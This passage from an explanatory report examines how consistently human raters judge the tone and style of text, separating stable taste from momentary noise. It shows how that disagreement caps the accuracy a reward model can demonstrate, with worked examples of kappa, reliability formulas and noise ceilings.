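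The evidence for this contrast is thin. Each pair of raters shared only about 14 texts for the appropriateness question, compared with about 40 for the dialect question. With 14 texts and answers split about evenly between yes and no, a kappa of 0.19 has a margin of error of roughly 0.5. Deas and colleagues also did not define "appropriate" in detail, because they wanted the raters' own views.

### From what a text does to whether it fits

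These results suggest that agreement tends to fall as the question moves from what a text does, to what it expresses, to whether it is fitting. Nobody would dispute that the warm ticket reply tells the traveller not to worry. Most people would probably say that it expresses concern for her, though some might hear only a stock phrase. People would disagree more about whether an airline ought to tell a stranger not to worry about a $40 fee, because the answer also depends on how they think companies should talk to their customers.

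Comparing kappas across studies is a poor test of this rule. Kumar and colleagues' measure gives partial credit for near misses, while Chun and colleagues' treats it as complete disagreement if one rater chooses sadness and another chooses anger. Comparing questions within a study is safer, and there is good evidence there that agreement falls between visible acts and what a reply expresses. Kumar and colleagues' experts had kappas of about 0.7 or more for most visible acts, but between 0.29 and 0.53 for whether a reply expressed warmth, validation or understanding.

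The evidence on how agreement changes between judging what a text expresses and judging whether it fits the situation comes mainly from about 14 texts in the dialect study. Kumar and colleagues also asked whether some replies seemed "appropriate to the conversation", and the experts' kappa was 0.49, close to the 0.53 for whether the same replies showed an understanding of the person's feelings. But that question also covered whether the replies were on topic, which is the easiest part of appropriateness to judge.

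Several of Kumar and colleagues' other results don't fit the rule. The experts agreed rather well (0.55 to 0.65) on whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated or cared for, although this requires guessing what another person would feel. Their answers to these questions overlapped so much that the questions were nearly redundant, so the experts may have been answering one general question about how good the reply was.

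Kappa was also high, at 0.66, for how much effort the supporter had put in, perhaps because a long reply looks like more work. It was only 0.28 for whether the language was accurate and easy to understand, probably because most short chat messages are easy to understand and so vary little, as with the formality of news sentences. Raters seem to agree when the texts differ enough and there is a visible cue, which questions about acts usually provide.

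### What training and definitions can repair

Low agreement might only reflect vague questions and untrained raters. Communication researchers normally write detailed definitions and train raters until they agree well enough. Kumar and colleagues skipped this step, so they describe their experts' agreement as a lower bound. They cite research on another measure of supportive talk, in which trained raters reached an alpha of 0.73 on 15-minute conversations. With training, people can therefore agree on more than simple features such as question marks.

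A little training may not be enough to bring crowdworkers into agreement with experts. The crowdworkers who rated one of the collections had up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice ratings. Their agreement with the experts on whether a reply explored the person's feelings was 0.51, compared with 0.76 among the experts. On warmth it was 0.70, higher than the experts' agreement with each other. Most people may already understand "warm" in much the same way, but "explore" had a more technical meaning for the experts, who gave little credit for a question like "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?"

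The more serious difficulty is that a clear definition can replace the original question with a narrower one. One of the schemes asks how far the supporter used paraphrasing to demonstrate understanding. Paraphrases are easier to spot than understanding, but a supporter can repeat somebody's words without understanding them, or show understanding without paraphrasing. In another collection, someone admits to feeling nothing after a grandfather's death, and the supporter replies, "Same, my grandpa was half a world away". The reply contains no paraphrase and shifts the focus to the supporter, yet it might have made the other person feel less alone. The experts' agreement on the narrower question wasn't high either, with a kappa of 0.43.

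Definitions can also reflect one school's idea of good support. The guide that Kumar and colleagues gave the models advises supporters to validate feelings before solving problems. In one example, a supporter tells a 52-year-old who has just lost a job that 52 is still young, and asks about unemployment benefits. The guide warns that this reply may feel minimising. Raters who have studied the guide will probably agree, much as researchers who follow Brown and Levinson agree that a compliment is an imposition. But someone who urgently needs money might be grateful for the question about benefits.

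Replacing the question does no harm if the new question is the one the developer cares about. An airline's house style may require every reply to restate the customer's problem, and trained raters can check that. If the airline wants customers to feel understood, it also needs evidence that the replies its raters score highly have that effect.

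## Why raters disagree, and whether they agree with themselves

Training and clearer definitions remove only some of the disagreement about tone. The rest may come from raters whose preferences are stable but differ from each other's, or from raters whose own answers change from day to day. A developer may need to give people with different stable preferences different replies, whereas day-to-day changes mostly cancel out in an average of enough ratings. A single round of ratings can look the same in both cases.

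### The parts of a score

A rater's score for a reply can be treated as a sum:

score = overall average + text + leniency + taste + occasion

"Text" is how far the whole group places this reply above or below the average reply. Leniency is how generously this rater scores replies in general. Taste is how much more or less this rater likes this kind of reply than the first three parts would predict. Occasion covers whatever changes from one sitting to the next, such as tiredness, a misread sentence, or the reply the rater happened to see just before. If the parts are independent of one another, their variances add up too:

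total variance = V_text + V_leniency + V_taste + V_occasion

Suppose Ana and Ben score the tone of the warm and curt ticket replies from 0 to 10, then score them again a month later. The table shows their first scores and two possible sets of second scores.

| | First round | Second round, if they differ in taste | Second round, if the first was noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, warm reply | 9 | 9 | 5 |
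| Ana, curt reply | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Ben, warm reply | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Ben, curt reply | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The four first-round scores average 5. The warm reply averages 6 and the curt one 4, so the text adds or subtracts 1. Ana averages 6 and Ben 4, so leniency also adds or subtracts 1. Ana should therefore have given the warm reply 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, but she gave it 9. The other three scores are also 2 points away from their predicted values. Those 2 points could be taste, if Ana likes warmth and Ben likes brevity, or they could be chance, and the first round fits both explanations equally well.

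If the scores repeat in the second round, the 2 points reflect taste, and neither reply will suit both people. If the second round looks like the last column, Ana's averages over the two rounds are 7 for the warm reply and 5 for the curt one, and Ben's are 5 and 3. Both then prefer the warm reply by 2 points, and the apparent clash of tastes disappears. Real ratings are less tidy, so researchers need many replies and many raters to tell taste from inconsistency.

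With real data, the analysis relies mostly on two correlations. A rater's leniency affects neither, because adding a constant to all of that rater's scores doesn't change a correlation.

correlation between two raters = V_text / (V_text + V_taste + V_occasion)

correlation of a rater with themselves = (V_text + V_taste) / (V_text + V_taste + V_occasion)

The share of variance due to taste is the raters' correlation with themselves minus their correlation with each other, and the share due to the occasion is 1 minus their correlation with themselves. If two raters have a correlation of 0.4 with each other and 0.8 with themselves, then 40% of the variance comes from the text, 40% from taste and 20% from the occasion. If their correlation with themselves is only 0.45, taste accounts for 5% and the occasion for 55%.

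Leniency also doesn't affect the result when raters compare two replies, because someone who scores everything a point higher than other people still picks the same winners. Taste and occasion are therefore the sources of disagreement that matter for a reward trained on comparisons.

"Taste" in this sense includes more than what people like. Raters can misread unclear instructions the same way every time, and a retest would count that as taste too. Harvey and colleagues list five sources of trouble with labels: raters who don't follow the instructions, instructions that leave too much open, texts that contain too little information, judgments that depend on the rater's values, and raters from the wrong population. They also cite evidence that managers often blame raters for low agreement and refuse to pay them, when the instructions or the texts are more likely to be the cause.

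### Age, race and education

Some stable differences between raters may follow group lines. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) looked for such differences among 506 raters whose sex, age and race matched the US population. The raters imagined that a colleague had sent them each of 3,718 work emails and scored it from 1 (not polite at all) to 5 (very polite). Of the emails, 1,372 came from the energy company Enron, and the rest were versions that other participants had rewritten to sound more polite. Agreement across the 25,042 ratings, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.43.

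| Raters | Compared with | Difference in score for the same email |
|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | −0.04 |
| Black | Asian | +0.19 |
| White | Asian | +0.06 |
| College degree | High school | −0.15 |
| Graduate degree | High school | −0.14 |
| Aged 30–34 | Aged 18–25 | +0.08 |
| Aged 50–54 | Aged 18–25 | +0.31 |

Every older age group gave higher scores than the youngest, by 0.08 to 0.31 points. Emails that people had deliberately rewritten to be more polite scored 0.8 points higher on average than the originals (3.6 against 2.8), which is more than twice the largest gap between age groups.

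Some of the gaps are also less certain than they look. The statistical model accounts for some emails being more polite than others, but not for each rater having supplied about 50 scores. If one 52-year-old is very lenient, all 50 of their scores raise the average for that age group. There were ten age groups, with an average of about 50 people in each. If people's leniency has a standard deviation of half a point, the gap between two such groups will vary by about 0.1 by chance, more than three times the standard error of 0.03 that Pei and Jurgens report. After correcting for this, a gap of 0.3 would probably still be distinguishable from chance, but a gap of 0.08 would not. The pattern by age is also irregular. Raters aged 25 to 29 gave scores 0.29 points higher than the youngest group did, while those aged 30 to 34 gave scores only 0.08 points higher, which is hard to explain by age itself.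 The education gaps are probably more reliable, because there were only three education levels and so the groups were larger.

All these shifts are differences in leniency. The groups might still rank the emails the same way, so the shifts may have little effect on a reward trained on comparisons.

The study's separate results on offensive Reddit comments seem more worrying. White raters' average scores had a correlation of 0.66 with an earlier set of scores for the same comments, against about 0.4 for Black and Asian raters. Pei and Jurgens infer that White people probably produced the earlier scores, but the number of raters could explain the whole gap. Each comment had only eight or nine ratings. In a sample that matches the American population, about six of these would come from White raters and about one from a Black rater, and an average of six ratings is much less noisy than a single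 rating. The study's alpha for offensiveness was 0.29. If that is the reliability of one rater, a group whose six-rater averages have a correlation of 0.66 with the earlier scores would have a correlation of only about 0.42 with one rater per comment.

Even a real difference between groups is a weak predictor of how lenient a particular person will be. Suppose two groups differ by 0.2 points in average leniency, and leniency within each group has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If we pick one person from each group at random, the person from the more lenient group will be the more lenient one only 61% of the time.

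*Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict how individual people would rate texts. Telling the models a rater's gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve the predictions. Training on the person's own ratings improved them by a relatively large margin. Other traits might have worked better than these four, according to the paper.

The second result is mild evidence that the differences between raters are stable. If people's scores differed only because of passing noise, someone's other ratings wouldn't help predict their next one. But part of the improvement could come from the models learning that a certain person always scores high. That would be leniency again, whereas personalised rewards need evidence that people differ in taste.

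### Schools of taste

Some of the best evidence of taste comes from the grading of student essays. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), Diederich, French and Carlton had 53 readers grade 300 papers by first-year college students on a nine-point scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers left the grading uncontrolled to find out how educated people's opinions differ.

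The median correlation between two readers was 0.31. No paper received fewer than five different grades, and 94% of them received at least seven. (The spread of grades sounds worse than it is, because with 53 readers it takes only one eccentric to add another grade. The correlation is the better guide.)

Diederich and colleagues then grouped the readers using factor analysis, the method Biber used to group textual features. They found a substantial core of agreement on the papers' general merit, plus five "schools of thought". The schools differed in whether they gave most weight to ideas, organisation, wording, correctness, or the personality that came through in the writing.

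Profession explained little of the disagreement. Readers in each field agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with others in their own field, so lawyers, for example, did not share a distinct taste. One possible reason is that the English teachers graded more consistently, since a consistent grader's scores correlate better with everyone's.

A single round of grading can reveal a taste that several readers share, because passing noise wouldn't make ten of them depart from the general opinion in the same direction on the same papers. But factor analysis can also find groups in chance patterns. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) studied 20 readers and 38 essays and found considerable general agreement, along with three weak groups that they said might be due to chance. The correlation between two unrelated readers typically differs from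 zero by about 0.16 with 38 essays but by only about 0.06 with 300, the number in the later study, so that study's five schools are less likely to be due to chance.

Factor analysis can't identify a taste that only one reader has. Diederich and colleagues attribute more than half of the variability in grades to "error" or to the preferences of individual readers, and they count the two together. That total would include both one reader's dislike of semicolons and another's tiredness on page 200, which is the same problem as with Ana's extra 2 points.

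### People without an opinion

A good part of this variation may be noise. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the ratings used to train language models contain many non-attitudes, along with "constructed preferences", which raters form on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

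Their main example of a non-attitude is a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100. They couldn't think of any preference someone might have about such a minimal exchange. That is less obvious for tone, which is most of what a greeting contains. One person could find "Hi there! How can I help you today?" friendly and another could find it annoyingly chirpy, but the same person is much less likely to hold both views unless the context changed. PRISM's raters scored several models' replies to the same opening message, so the greeting may have earned 10 next to a better reply and 100 next to a worse one. The low score would then reflect a real judgment about how the replies compared, rather than about the greeting itself.

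Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a rater had given the same model's identical reply two scores at least 15 points apart:

| Classification | Cases |
|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 |
| Constructed preference | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 |

One of the artifacts is a reply that only repeated the user's message. The same rater scored it 47 and then 1, probably because they had not read it properly the first time.

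The shares, including the 57% classed as non-attitudes, apply only to inconsistent ratings, because the researchers chose these 44 cases for their inconsistency. A rater with no opinions who always clicked on 50 would be consistent, and so would never appear among them. All 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges counted as non-attitudes, partly because one criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

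### How often raters contradict themselves

The same study's inconsistency rates also need careful interpretation. Of its 683 closely matched pairs, 136 were rated inconsistently, but only 65 of those had identical replies. In the others, the rater may have had a reason to change the score. The inconsistency rate for identical replies is at least about 10%, which is what it would be if all 683 pairs had been identical.

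Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median rater in PRISM gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs, but this figure doesn't measure how often people contradict themselves. It doesn't fit the 683 pairs, but it does fit a pool of 43,933 pairs in the paper's appendix, of which 54.9% had scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers matched pairs by how similar the prompts were, so the larger pool probably includes many different replies to the same prompt. Somebody who gives a good reply 80 and a bad one 40 isn't being inconsistent. The rate also stayed between 54% and 55% when the match was tightened from loosely similar prompts to identical ones, as we would expect if the scores differed because the replies did.

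In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much more consistent raters. Eight people rated how similar pairs of chatbot replies were on a five-point scale, first overall and a day later separately for meaning and for form, which included layout, sentence construction and register. In each round, every rater saw three of the pairs again with the two replies in reverse order.

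| Similarity | Same score on repeat | Changed by one point | Changed by more | Alpha between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16 of 24 | 8 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 6 | 0 | 0.61 |

These results conflict less with PRISM than they seem to. One point on a five-point scale is a quarter of its range, equivalent to 25 points out of 100, so the 15-point rule would count between 21% and 33% of these repeats as inconsistent. Those figures overstate the inconsistency, because a slight change of mind can move a rater from 3 to 4. The clearer difference from PRISM is that nobody jumped from one end of the scale to the other. But with only 24 repeats, changes of more than one point could happen about 12% of the time and still not appear in the sample.

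The test also made it easy for raters to agree with themselves. As few as 12 other pairs separated a repeat from the original. The raters needed about an hour for both rounds, so the gap could be less than ten minutes, and some of them may have remembered their first score. They also judged how similar the replies were, not which one they preferred, and mood has less effect on judgments of similarity.

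Raters were most consistent with themselves when scoring meaning, but agreed with each other least. Few ratings were repeated, so this is weak evidence, but each rater may have had a steady idea of what counts as saying the same thing, which differed from other raters' ideas. They agreed more about form, perhaps because much of it is visible at a glance. Whether both replies used lists was the best single predictor of the form ratings, with a correlation of 0.59.

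### Four months later

After a longer gap, raters are less likely to remember their earlier scores. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three people scored 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (completely objective) to 100 (completely subjective). They were judging whether a text expresses opinions, but tone affected their scores, as they tended to rate slang and emoticons as subjective. Four months later, two of the three scored 250 of the texts again. The researchers had picked 220 of these because one person's score had differed by more than 50 points from the average of the other two.

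In the first round, the correlations between pairs of raters on the 250 texts ranged from −0.24 to 0.15. In the second round, four months later, the two returning raters' scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, but only at 0.58 and 0.42 with their own first-round scores.

Much of the two raters' original disagreement must have been temporary, because settled differences in taste would have made them disagree again the second time. The researchers' choice of texts explains part of this, since the widest disagreements tend to include texts that a rater scored uncharacteristically, and raters rarely repeat such scores. For the same reason, the self-agreement figures of 0.58 and 0.42 are probably lower than they would be on ordinary texts. On the 30 texts chosen for small or moderate disagreement, most scores moved by 25 points or less.

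One rater reported that after several opinionated texts in a row, they began to look for signs of objectivity and scored the next text as more objective than they otherwise would have. Each rater saw the texts in a different random order, so this effect could make two people with identical standards disagree.

The raters' stated confidence had almost no relation to how much they disagreed (a correlation of −0.09). A fourth rater, who joined later, was "not at all certain" about 392 of the 1,000 texts, but her scores agreed with the others' at least as well as theirs had agreed with one another.

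### When raters learn

A changed answer can also mean the rater has learned something. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people looked for 20 social influence techniques, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues. Each labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the first 30 again.

Alpha averaged 0.44 between a person's first and second labels. Between different people, it was 0.32 in the first round and 0.33 in the second. If we treat these values as correlations, which is only roughly right, about a third of the variance comes from the text, a tenth from taste, and more than half from changes within the rater. Here too, raters were more consistent about things they could point to. They kept 75% of their "flattery" labels but only 41% of "liking" labels, which they most often changed to the more specific "labeling".

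Markiewicz and colleagues believe the raters became more competent. A language model given 30 labelled examples matched the labels of the middle batch slightly better when the examples came from the second round (0.536 against 0.521, where 1 is a perfect match). But the same 25 people had labelled the middle batch, so the result could also mean they had settled into habits. The raters' certainty rose from 3.67 to 3.92 out of 5, while their agreement with one another hardly changed.

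### Using repeated ratings

Harvey and colleagues note that test-retest reliability might separate subjectivity from random error, yet hardly any papers in computational linguistics report it. There is also no agreed interval between the first rating and the second. If the interval is too short, raters remember their answers, and if it is too long, they may have learned or changed their minds.

Cost is a poor reason not to check whether raters agree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

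Using such scores to drop the least consistent raters can change what the ratings measure. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters rated requests 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half did, so keeping only the more consistent half would have made the standard stricter as well as less noisy. Developers also can't identify inconsistent raters in advance, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

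That result depends on how the researchers measured consistency. They looked at how widely a person's scores varied among different requests on the same theme, relative to that person's scores in general. Someone who saw real differences between two requests about privacy would therefore look inconsistent. The same could happen with tone. A traveller may want warmth when her flight is cancelled and brevity when she asks for a gate number. If a developer groups both replies under "airline", her ratings will look inconsistent even if she has the same preferences every time she flies.

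## How disagreement limits the accuracy a reward can show

Developers check a reward by comparing its scores with people's judgments of replies it wasn't trained on. If those judgments are noisy, even a perfect reward will seem to make mistakes, because some of the judgments are random errors. A reward that matches 70% of people's choices could be mediocre or nearly perfect, depending on how much people agree with each other. The noise ceiling is the score a perfect reward would get, and how to calculate it depends on whether people rated single replies or chose between two.

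### Ratings

Suppose that each rating is the text's true score plus an error. "True score" here only means the average that an unlimited number of raters from the same group would give. If V_true is the variance of the true scores and V_error is the variance of one rater's errors, averaging k raters divides the error variance by k:

reliability of the average = V_true / (V_true + V_error / k)

This is the ICC for a panel's average. A perfect reward would give every text its true score. The errors are unrelated to the true scores, so the covariance between the perfect reward's scores and the panel's averages is simply V_true. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

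highest possible correlation = V_true / √(V_true × (V_true + V_error / k)) = √(reliability of the average)

*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) uses this square root as the ceiling on how well language models can predict people's average ratings.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a larger or smaller panel, provided that the added raters resemble the existing ones. If R₁ is the reliability of one rater and R_k that of the average of k raters, then

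R_k = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

The Spearman–Brown formula can also be rearranged to give the reliability of a single rater, R₁ = R_k / (k − (k − 1) × R_k), where R_k is the reliability of the average of k raters. The formality ratings that Pavlick and Tetreault analysed, with five raters per sentence, had an ICC of 0.39 for news. This puts the ceiling on a reward's correlation with the average rating at √0.39, or about 0.62, and the reliability of a single rater at 0.39 / (5 − 4 × 0.39), or about 0.113. A panel would need 9 × (1 − 0.113) / 0.113, or about 71, raters to reach a reliability of 0.9.

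| Kind of text | Reliability of five raters | Highest possible correlation | Reliability of one rater | Raters needed for a reliability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 10 |
| Answers to questions online | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 12 |
| Blogs | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 33 |
| News | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 71 |

The number of raters needed depends heavily on the ICC. Pavlick and Tetreault give a margin of 0.05 either way for news, so the number could be anywhere from 58 to 88. A reliability of 0.9 is also a demanding target, since it corresponds to a ceiling of 0.95. A developer who accepts a ceiling of 0.9 on news needs about 34 raters.

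Even 71 raters per sentence may be affordable, because only the test sentences require such precise labels. In training, errors on different sentences partly cancel out. Five ratings for each of the 2,775 news sentences come to about 13,900 ratings, enough to give 195 test sentences 71 ratings each.

Ceilings also affect comparisons between kinds of text. A reward can be about equally good at news and email even if its correlation with people's averages is 0.50 on news and 0.70 on email. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling estimates what it would be if the averages had no noise, which gives 0.80 for news and 0.77 for email.

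Disagreement among raters doesn't explain every low score, though. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a program that predicts from photographs how safe a street feels. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.262 with local people's ratings, and disagreement among those people limited the possible correlation to 0.737. Even with perfectly reliable ratings, the correlation would have been only about 0.36.

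### Beating a typical rater

A model can do better than a typical human rater and still be far from the ceiling. Wan and colleagues distinguish the two standards. They measure the typical rater by correlating each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. This correlation is lower than the ceiling because each person's own errors reduce it.

For the formality data, the expected correlation between one rater and the average of the other four is √(R₁ × R₄), which is about 0.63 for email and 0.20 for news. A model with a correlation of 0.30 on news would therefore beat the typical rater but reach less than half of the 0.62 ceiling.

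In practice, language models sometimes predict the average human rating as well as or better than a typical person does. Wan and colleagues asked 304 people and 16 language models how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a certain physical attribute, such as "a chiseled jawline". For women and non-binary people, the models' correlations with the average human ratings were mostly around or above the typical rater's. It is fair to call such a result "better than a human", but it compares a model's prediction of the average with the ratings of one person, which reflect that person's quirks.

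### When some texts have more ratings than others

The usual ICC calculation assumes that every text has the same number of ratings and that raters' errors are equally large for every text. Style ratings often violate the second assumption. In the formality data, the five scores for the advice about peppermint tea have a variance of 0.5, while the five for the email telling someone to go to hell have a variance of 5.3. Dividing these variances by five gives the error variance of each text's average score, which is 0.1 for the tea advice and about 1.1 for the email.

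Cumlin (2026), in *RHO-PERFECT*, drops both assumptions by estimating the noise separately for each text:

ρ-Perfect = √((V_averages − N) / V_averages)

V_averages is the variance of the texts' average ratings. To get N, one divides the variance of each text's ratings by the number of ratings it received, then averages the results over all texts. Suppose V_averages is 1 and each text's ratings have a variance of 2. If half the texts have four ratings and half have ten, the noise is 0.5 for the first half and 0.2 for the second, so N is 0.35 and the ceiling is √0.65, or 0.81. Cumlin recommends at least 50 texts with at least three ratings each.

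If the formula is right, the square of ρ-Perfect should equal the correlation between two separate rounds of ratings. Cumlin knew of no public dataset that people had rated twice, so he randomly split the raters of each of four existing datasets into two halves. He calculated ρ-Perfect from one half and compared its square with the actual correlation between the halves.

| Dataset | ρ-Perfect squared | Correlation between the halves |
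|---|---|---|
| Speech clips (BVCC) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Speech clips (SOMOS) | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Films (MovieLens) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Music (MERP) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The match is close, much closer than the ICC's for films, where the number of ratings ranges from 5 to 583. The ICC for films was 0.90, well above the actual correlation of 0.73.

The test can't show whether a new group would agree next year, because it compares two random halves of one group, which have the same average tastes and rated the texts under the same conditions. None of the datasets is about writing style, either. Lahiri's two rounds of formality ratings, which matched the ICCs well, are a little closer to what is needed because the second round had stricter requirements for workers.

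Cumlin also calculates separate ceilings for different parts of a dataset, which helps to locate a model's weaknesses. On 2,500 speech clips, a program's predictions of sound quality had a correlation of 0.87 with people's ratings, against a ceiling of 0.95. For clips with bursts of distortion, the correlation was 0.39 and the ceiling 0.70. Noisy ratings explain part of that drop, but the correlation also fell from 92% to 56% of the ceiling. The same comparison could show whether a reward is actually bad at judging formality in news or just has worse labels there.

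### Choosing between two replies

Most rewards are trained on choices between replies rather than ratings, so developers usually report accuracy, meaning the share of pairs in which the reward scores the chosen reply higher. Let q be the share of people who prefer the more popular reply in a pair. A reward based only on the two replies is most accurate when it always scores the more popular one higher, and it then matches a randomly chosen person's choice with probability q.

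If a share q of raters prefers the more popular reply, two random raters both prefer it or both prefer the other one with probability q² + (1 − q)². For the warm and curt ticket replies, 60 of 100 raters prefer the warm one, so two raters agree 0.36 + 0.16 = 52% of the time. A reward that always picks the warm reply matches a random rater's preference 60% of the time. It does better than a second rater because the second rater sometimes picks the less popular reply.

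The rate of agreement over a whole dataset, A, is the mean of q² + (1 − q)² over all pairs. The best possible accuracy is the mean of q. Knowing A isn't enough to find it, but does give a range. Let m be the popular reply's lead, 2q − 1, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone agrees. For each pair,

agreement = (1 + m²) / 2

best accuracy = (1 + m) / 2

The first line means that the average of m² over the dataset is 2A − 1. Since m lies between 0 and 1, its average can't be smaller than the average of m², and it can't be larger than the square root of that average. Putting these limits into the second line gives

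A ≤ best accuracy against a single vote ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The best accuracy equals A only if, on each pair, people are either unanimous or evenly split. It reaches the upper limit if the majority's share is the same on every pair.

The ceiling is at least as high as the agreement between people, although researchers often treat the two as equal. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this mistake in journal articles, university lectures and a well-known textbook's slides. They tested whether a model could exceed that agreement, using two simulated raters whose labels were partly random. Each rater labelled half of the training examples, and a simple model learned from the combined labels. On new examples, kappa was about 0.35 between the model and a rater, but only 0.16 between the two raters. The model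 could also agree with the raters more than they agreed with each other when they had different thresholds for a positive label, as long as it had most of the information they used.

### The study with 71.4% agreement

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treat agreement between experts as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on the experts' labels. Sixteen experts compared 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI systems, with at least three experts judging each pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers' own model reached 65.68%, and they conclude that it has closed most of the gap and that its remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs.

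With A at 0.714, the formula gives a maximum accuracy between 71.4% and 82.7% against a single expert's vote. But Lv and colleagues scored their model against the majority vote on each pair, which is less noisy than a single vote. With three votes, the majority favors the more popular report with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q). If q were 0.827 for every pair, a perfect model would match the majority label 92.1% of the time.

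The data can't determine where in this range the ceiling lies, because two hypothetical sets of experts would fit it equally well. In the first, all the experts agree on 42.8% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. In the second, 82.7% of the experts agree on each pair.

| | Unanimous or evenly split | Always 82.7% to 17.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Three experts all agree | 57.1% | 57.1% |
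| Five experts all agree | 46.4% | 38.7% |
| Best accuracy against one vote | 71.4% | 82.7% |
| Best accuracy against the majority of three | 71.4% | 92.1% |

With three votes per pair, the two sets look exactly alike, and the share of unanimous pairs in each is close to the 57.8% in the real data. They begin to differ only with a fourth or fifth vote.

How good the model's 65.68% is therefore depends on the ceiling. Guessing would score 50%, so if the ceiling is 71.4%, the model has achieved 73% of the possible improvement over guessing. If the ceiling is 92.1%, it has achieved 37%, and most of its errors are not due to disagreement. The test set contained roughly a tenth of the pairs, so the model's score is also uncertain by about four percentage points.

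The ceiling also depends on the topic and on how the researchers chose the pairs. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation but 0.348 for the arts. When people choose each option about half the time, kappa is roughly 2A − 1, so the ceiling against one vote would be between 75% and 85% for law and between 67% and 79% for the arts. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question. If some of the reports had been obviously bad, experts would have agreed more and the ceiling would have been higher.

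### Ceilings from a handful of votes

When there are few votes, estimating q as the winning reply's share of them makes people look more united than they are. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the warm ticket reply and three of them vote. They will be unanimous 28% of the time and split two to one the other 72%, so the winning reply gets an average of 0.28 × 100% + 0.72 × 67% = 76% of the votes. The ceiling appears to be 76% when it is really 60%. With five votes, it would appear to be 70%, and with 25 votes, about 62%.

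Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, run into this problem. Panels of five professional designers compared AI-generated graphics on criteria such as mood and tone. The researchers wanted to know how often one designer agrees with the majority of the other four, but their formula takes the winner's share of all five votes. That counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority they are supposed to match. The average came to 74.1%, which they treat as the ceiling for a single rater. Five people tossing coins would score 68.75% on this formula, even though nobody can predict a coin toss more than half the time. (Zhu and colleagues give 62.5% as the figure for random voting, but that is how often five coin tosses split three to two.)

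Their published vote counts allow a better estimate. The designers split five to nothing on 17.3% of the pairs, four to one on 36.1% and three to two on 46.6%. Two designers agree on all pairs of the first kind, and on average 60% of the time on the second and 40% on the third, so A is

0.173 + 0.361 × 0.6 + 0.466 × 0.4 = 0.576

The ceiling against one designer's vote is then between 57.6% and 69.5%, and the 74.1% is above that range. The extra votes narrow the range to about 63% to 69%, because only some distributions of opinion would produce both this rate of agreement and this share of unanimous pairs. The ceiling for predicting the majority of the five is between about 70% and 81%. These ranges are rough because the same few designers judged every pair, but they cast doubt on Zhu and colleagues' advice to treat any accuracy above 78% as suspect.

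Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, shows how much the estimated limit on accuracy can depend on the method used. The main data are about 58,000 texts labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 people each. If the labels are taken at face value, a perfect model choosing among seven broad categories would be wrong 25.8% of the time. Correcting for the small number of raters raises this to 39.1%. An existing program was wrong 38.8% of the time, so it could improve by 13 percentage points according to the first estimate and not at all according to the second.

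Correcting for few raters isn't enough, because some of the disagreement comes from careless mistakes rather than from texts that people read differently. Counting those mistakes as ambiguity makes the task seem harder than it is. With so few labels per text, the two problems are hard to separate. Depending on how Inoshita handled them, the unavoidable share of the program's errors ranged from 38% to 103%. A share can't exceed 100%, so at least some of the methods overstate the ambiguity. The only conclusion that held up in every check was that at least about 33% of the program's errors are unavoidable. The estimates also varied widely for offensive language and irony, which are closer to tone.

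### What more raters can't fix

Adding raters makes a group's average more certain, but it doesn't bring that average any closer to what an individual reader thinks. For the formality of news sentences, going from 5 raters to 71 raises a reward's highest possible correlation with the group's average from 0.62 to 0.95. Its highest possible correlation with one person's rating stays at √0.113, or 0.34, however many people rate the sentences.

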